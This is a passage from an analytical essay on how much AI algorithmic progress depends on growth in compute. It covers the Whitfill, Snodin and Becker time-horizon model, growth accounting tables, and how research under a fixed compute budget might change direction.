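This calculation assumes that companies divide their research budgets efficiently and that people and compute can replace each other to some extent. If researchers can do nothing without compute to test their ideas, Nelson's objection applies and the 72 per cent means little. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily compute and researchers replace each other, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the attempt was inconclusive.

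### A model that gives compute all the credit

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, considered the extreme case of compute's influence on algorithms. They forecast the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

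Their model has two parts. First, the horizon H depends only on effective compute, so

growth of H = γ × (growth of T + growth of A)

T is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from one per cent more compute. Second, algorithms improve according to a standard economic model of research:

yearly improvement in A = constant × A^(1−b) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, and λ measures how much more progress a larger E brings. The constant b is above zero, which means that each further percentage gain in efficiency is harder to find than the last. The percentage growth of A therefore falls as A rises unless E keeps growing. In the long run, the two effects balance when

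growth of A = (λ/b) × growth of E

If companies always divide their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, T and E grow at the same rate. Substituting into the first equation gives

growth of H = γ × (1 + λ/b) × growth of compute

Whitfill and colleagues observed that the horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute had both grown at steady rates. In their model, this can happen only if γ is constant, so the horizon's growth rate must be proportional to that of compute. If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon.

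If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, effective compute grows almost 16-fold. If the growth of compute then halves on a logarithmic scale, to 2.1-fold a year, effective compute should grow 7.4-fold if algorithmic progress is independent of compute. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic improvement also slows, to 1.9-fold, and effective compute grows only fourfold. Growth accounting attributes 45 per cent of the original growth to algorithms, although in this model all of that growth ultimately comes from compute.

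If compute were frozen, algorithmic progress would slow gradually. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this adjustment period because it lasts only months while compute is growing fast, but it would last much longer after a complete freeze. If b were 1 and algorithms had been improving threefold a year, they would improve 2.1-fold in the first year of the freeze and 6.5-fold over five years, compared with 243-fold on the old trend.

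### How well the evidence supports it

The main conclusion depends on the assumption that compute is the only input to research. Whitfill and colleagues say this assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more compute. Steady growth in the past does not support the assumption over the alternatives. Staff numbers also rose over the period, so a model in which algorithmic progress depended on staff, or simply on time, could fit as well. Economists have long had the same difficulty with capital that grows steadily.

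They tested a different part of the model, the assumption that γ is constant. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, compute varies while the algorithms stay nearly the same, so if γ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. One slope shared by both families explained 91 per cent of the variation within the groups they compared, or 95 per cent after they adjusted for the balance between model size and training text, which varied because Llama models of every size were trained on the same text. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and they do not call the result decisive. It supports a constant γ, but it cannot show whether compute drives algorithmic progress, because algorithms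 hardly changed within each family.

They also tried adding researchers to the model. With an estimated weight of about two thirds for researchers, and OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, they found that halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of the horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The result changes little because compute still raises the horizon directly through training. In the earlier calculation, the same weight and staff growth would lower compute's total credit from 88 to 81 per cent.

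Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their model, AI systems reach a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029, as they would if the old trend continued. At 80 per cent reliability the delay is seven years. If longer horizons require ever larger increases in compute, as the flattening line might suggest, even a one-week horizon at 50 per cent reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

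The premise of steady growth has since weakened. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, less than half the earlier figure, although a later correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. If growth in the horizon were strictly proportional to growth in compute, compute growth would have had to speed up by as much. If it did not, something else has helped to lengthen the horizon, perhaps a change in how companies use their compute, such as more reinforcement learning, or the help that AI systems now give researchers.

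### Algorithms that pay for chips

Better algorithms also lead to more compute, because a better model earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens at individual companies. To model it, they assume that investment in compute rises in proportion to output, as Solow assumed for capital. Klenow and Rodríguez-Clare rely on the same kind of assumption when they argue that productivity deserves the credit for the capital it induces.

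Investors supply most of the money for compute and act on what they expect future models to earn, so an impressive new algorithm could raise a company's budget long before it raises sales. But budgets also depend on interest rates, competition and investors' enthusiasm, which have little to do with any particular algorithm. Some growth in compute needs no extra money. By Korinek and McKelvey's figures, about a fifth of the growth in American AI compute in 2024 came from getting more computing for each dollar.

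The table shows how the answer depends on these links, using the same 4.5-fold growth in compute and threefold algorithmic progress as before. Each figure is the share of growth in effective compute that would be lost in the long run if one of the two stopped growing.

| Assumption | Compute stops growing | Algorithms stop improving |
|---|---|---|
| Neither affects the other | 58% | 42% |
| Algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute | 100% | 42% |
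| Growth in compute depends entirely on better algorithms | 58% | 100% |

Only the first row agrees with the usual accounting, and it is the only row where the losses add up to 100 per cent. The other two rows are probably not exactly right, because researchers also contribute ideas and some investment would have come anyway. If both links operate in part, both losses are larger than in the first row.

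We cannot tell from a company's past growth which row comes closest, because its compute has grown while its algorithms have improved. An unexpected chip shortage would be more informative, provided it did not also change how many researchers the company employed. A sudden change in borrowing costs could also help, since it would alter the compute budget for reasons unrelated to algorithms.

### What researchers might find on a fixed budget

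Even a chip shortage would show only what happens while researchers keep their current plans. As mentioned earlier, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that plans for large runs led companies to methods suited to them. This is an example of what economists call directed technical change, in which researchers look for the kind of progress that suits the resources they expect to have. A company that expects ten times the compute next year has little reason to look for a method that would keep improving small models for a decade.

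Cunningham and colleagues imagine the opposite situation, in which researchers know of designs that would produce far more capable systems but lack the compute to run them. This is unlikely, because researchers have little incentive to develop a method that needs more compute than they can get, and could not test it. Under a long-term limit on compute, they might instead find methods that make better and better use of small runs, as might an AI system that had to improve itself with a fixed amount of compute. Academic laboratories already do this to some extent.

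If researchers turned to other problems when compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress might slow and then recover. Compute would then be less essential than it seems from past progress. Similarly, Jones and Tonetti's frozen economy would look different if engineers who could not automate new tasks had instead worked on tools that made people more productive.

But a limit on compute would also limit experiments. Researchers with a fixed amount of compute could test many small models instead of one large one, so they might still make progress quickly. They would run out of easy improvements sooner, though, if each new idea needed more testing than the last. Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate how strong the change of direction would be.

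The closest evidence so far is Forethought's extrapolated 155-fold efficiency gain, mentioned earlier, for small training runs of a fixed size. That figure could underestimate the gain under fixed budgets, because most companies were not trying to improve such small models. It could also overestimate it, because the companies' experiment budgets were growing severalfold each year while they found the methods.
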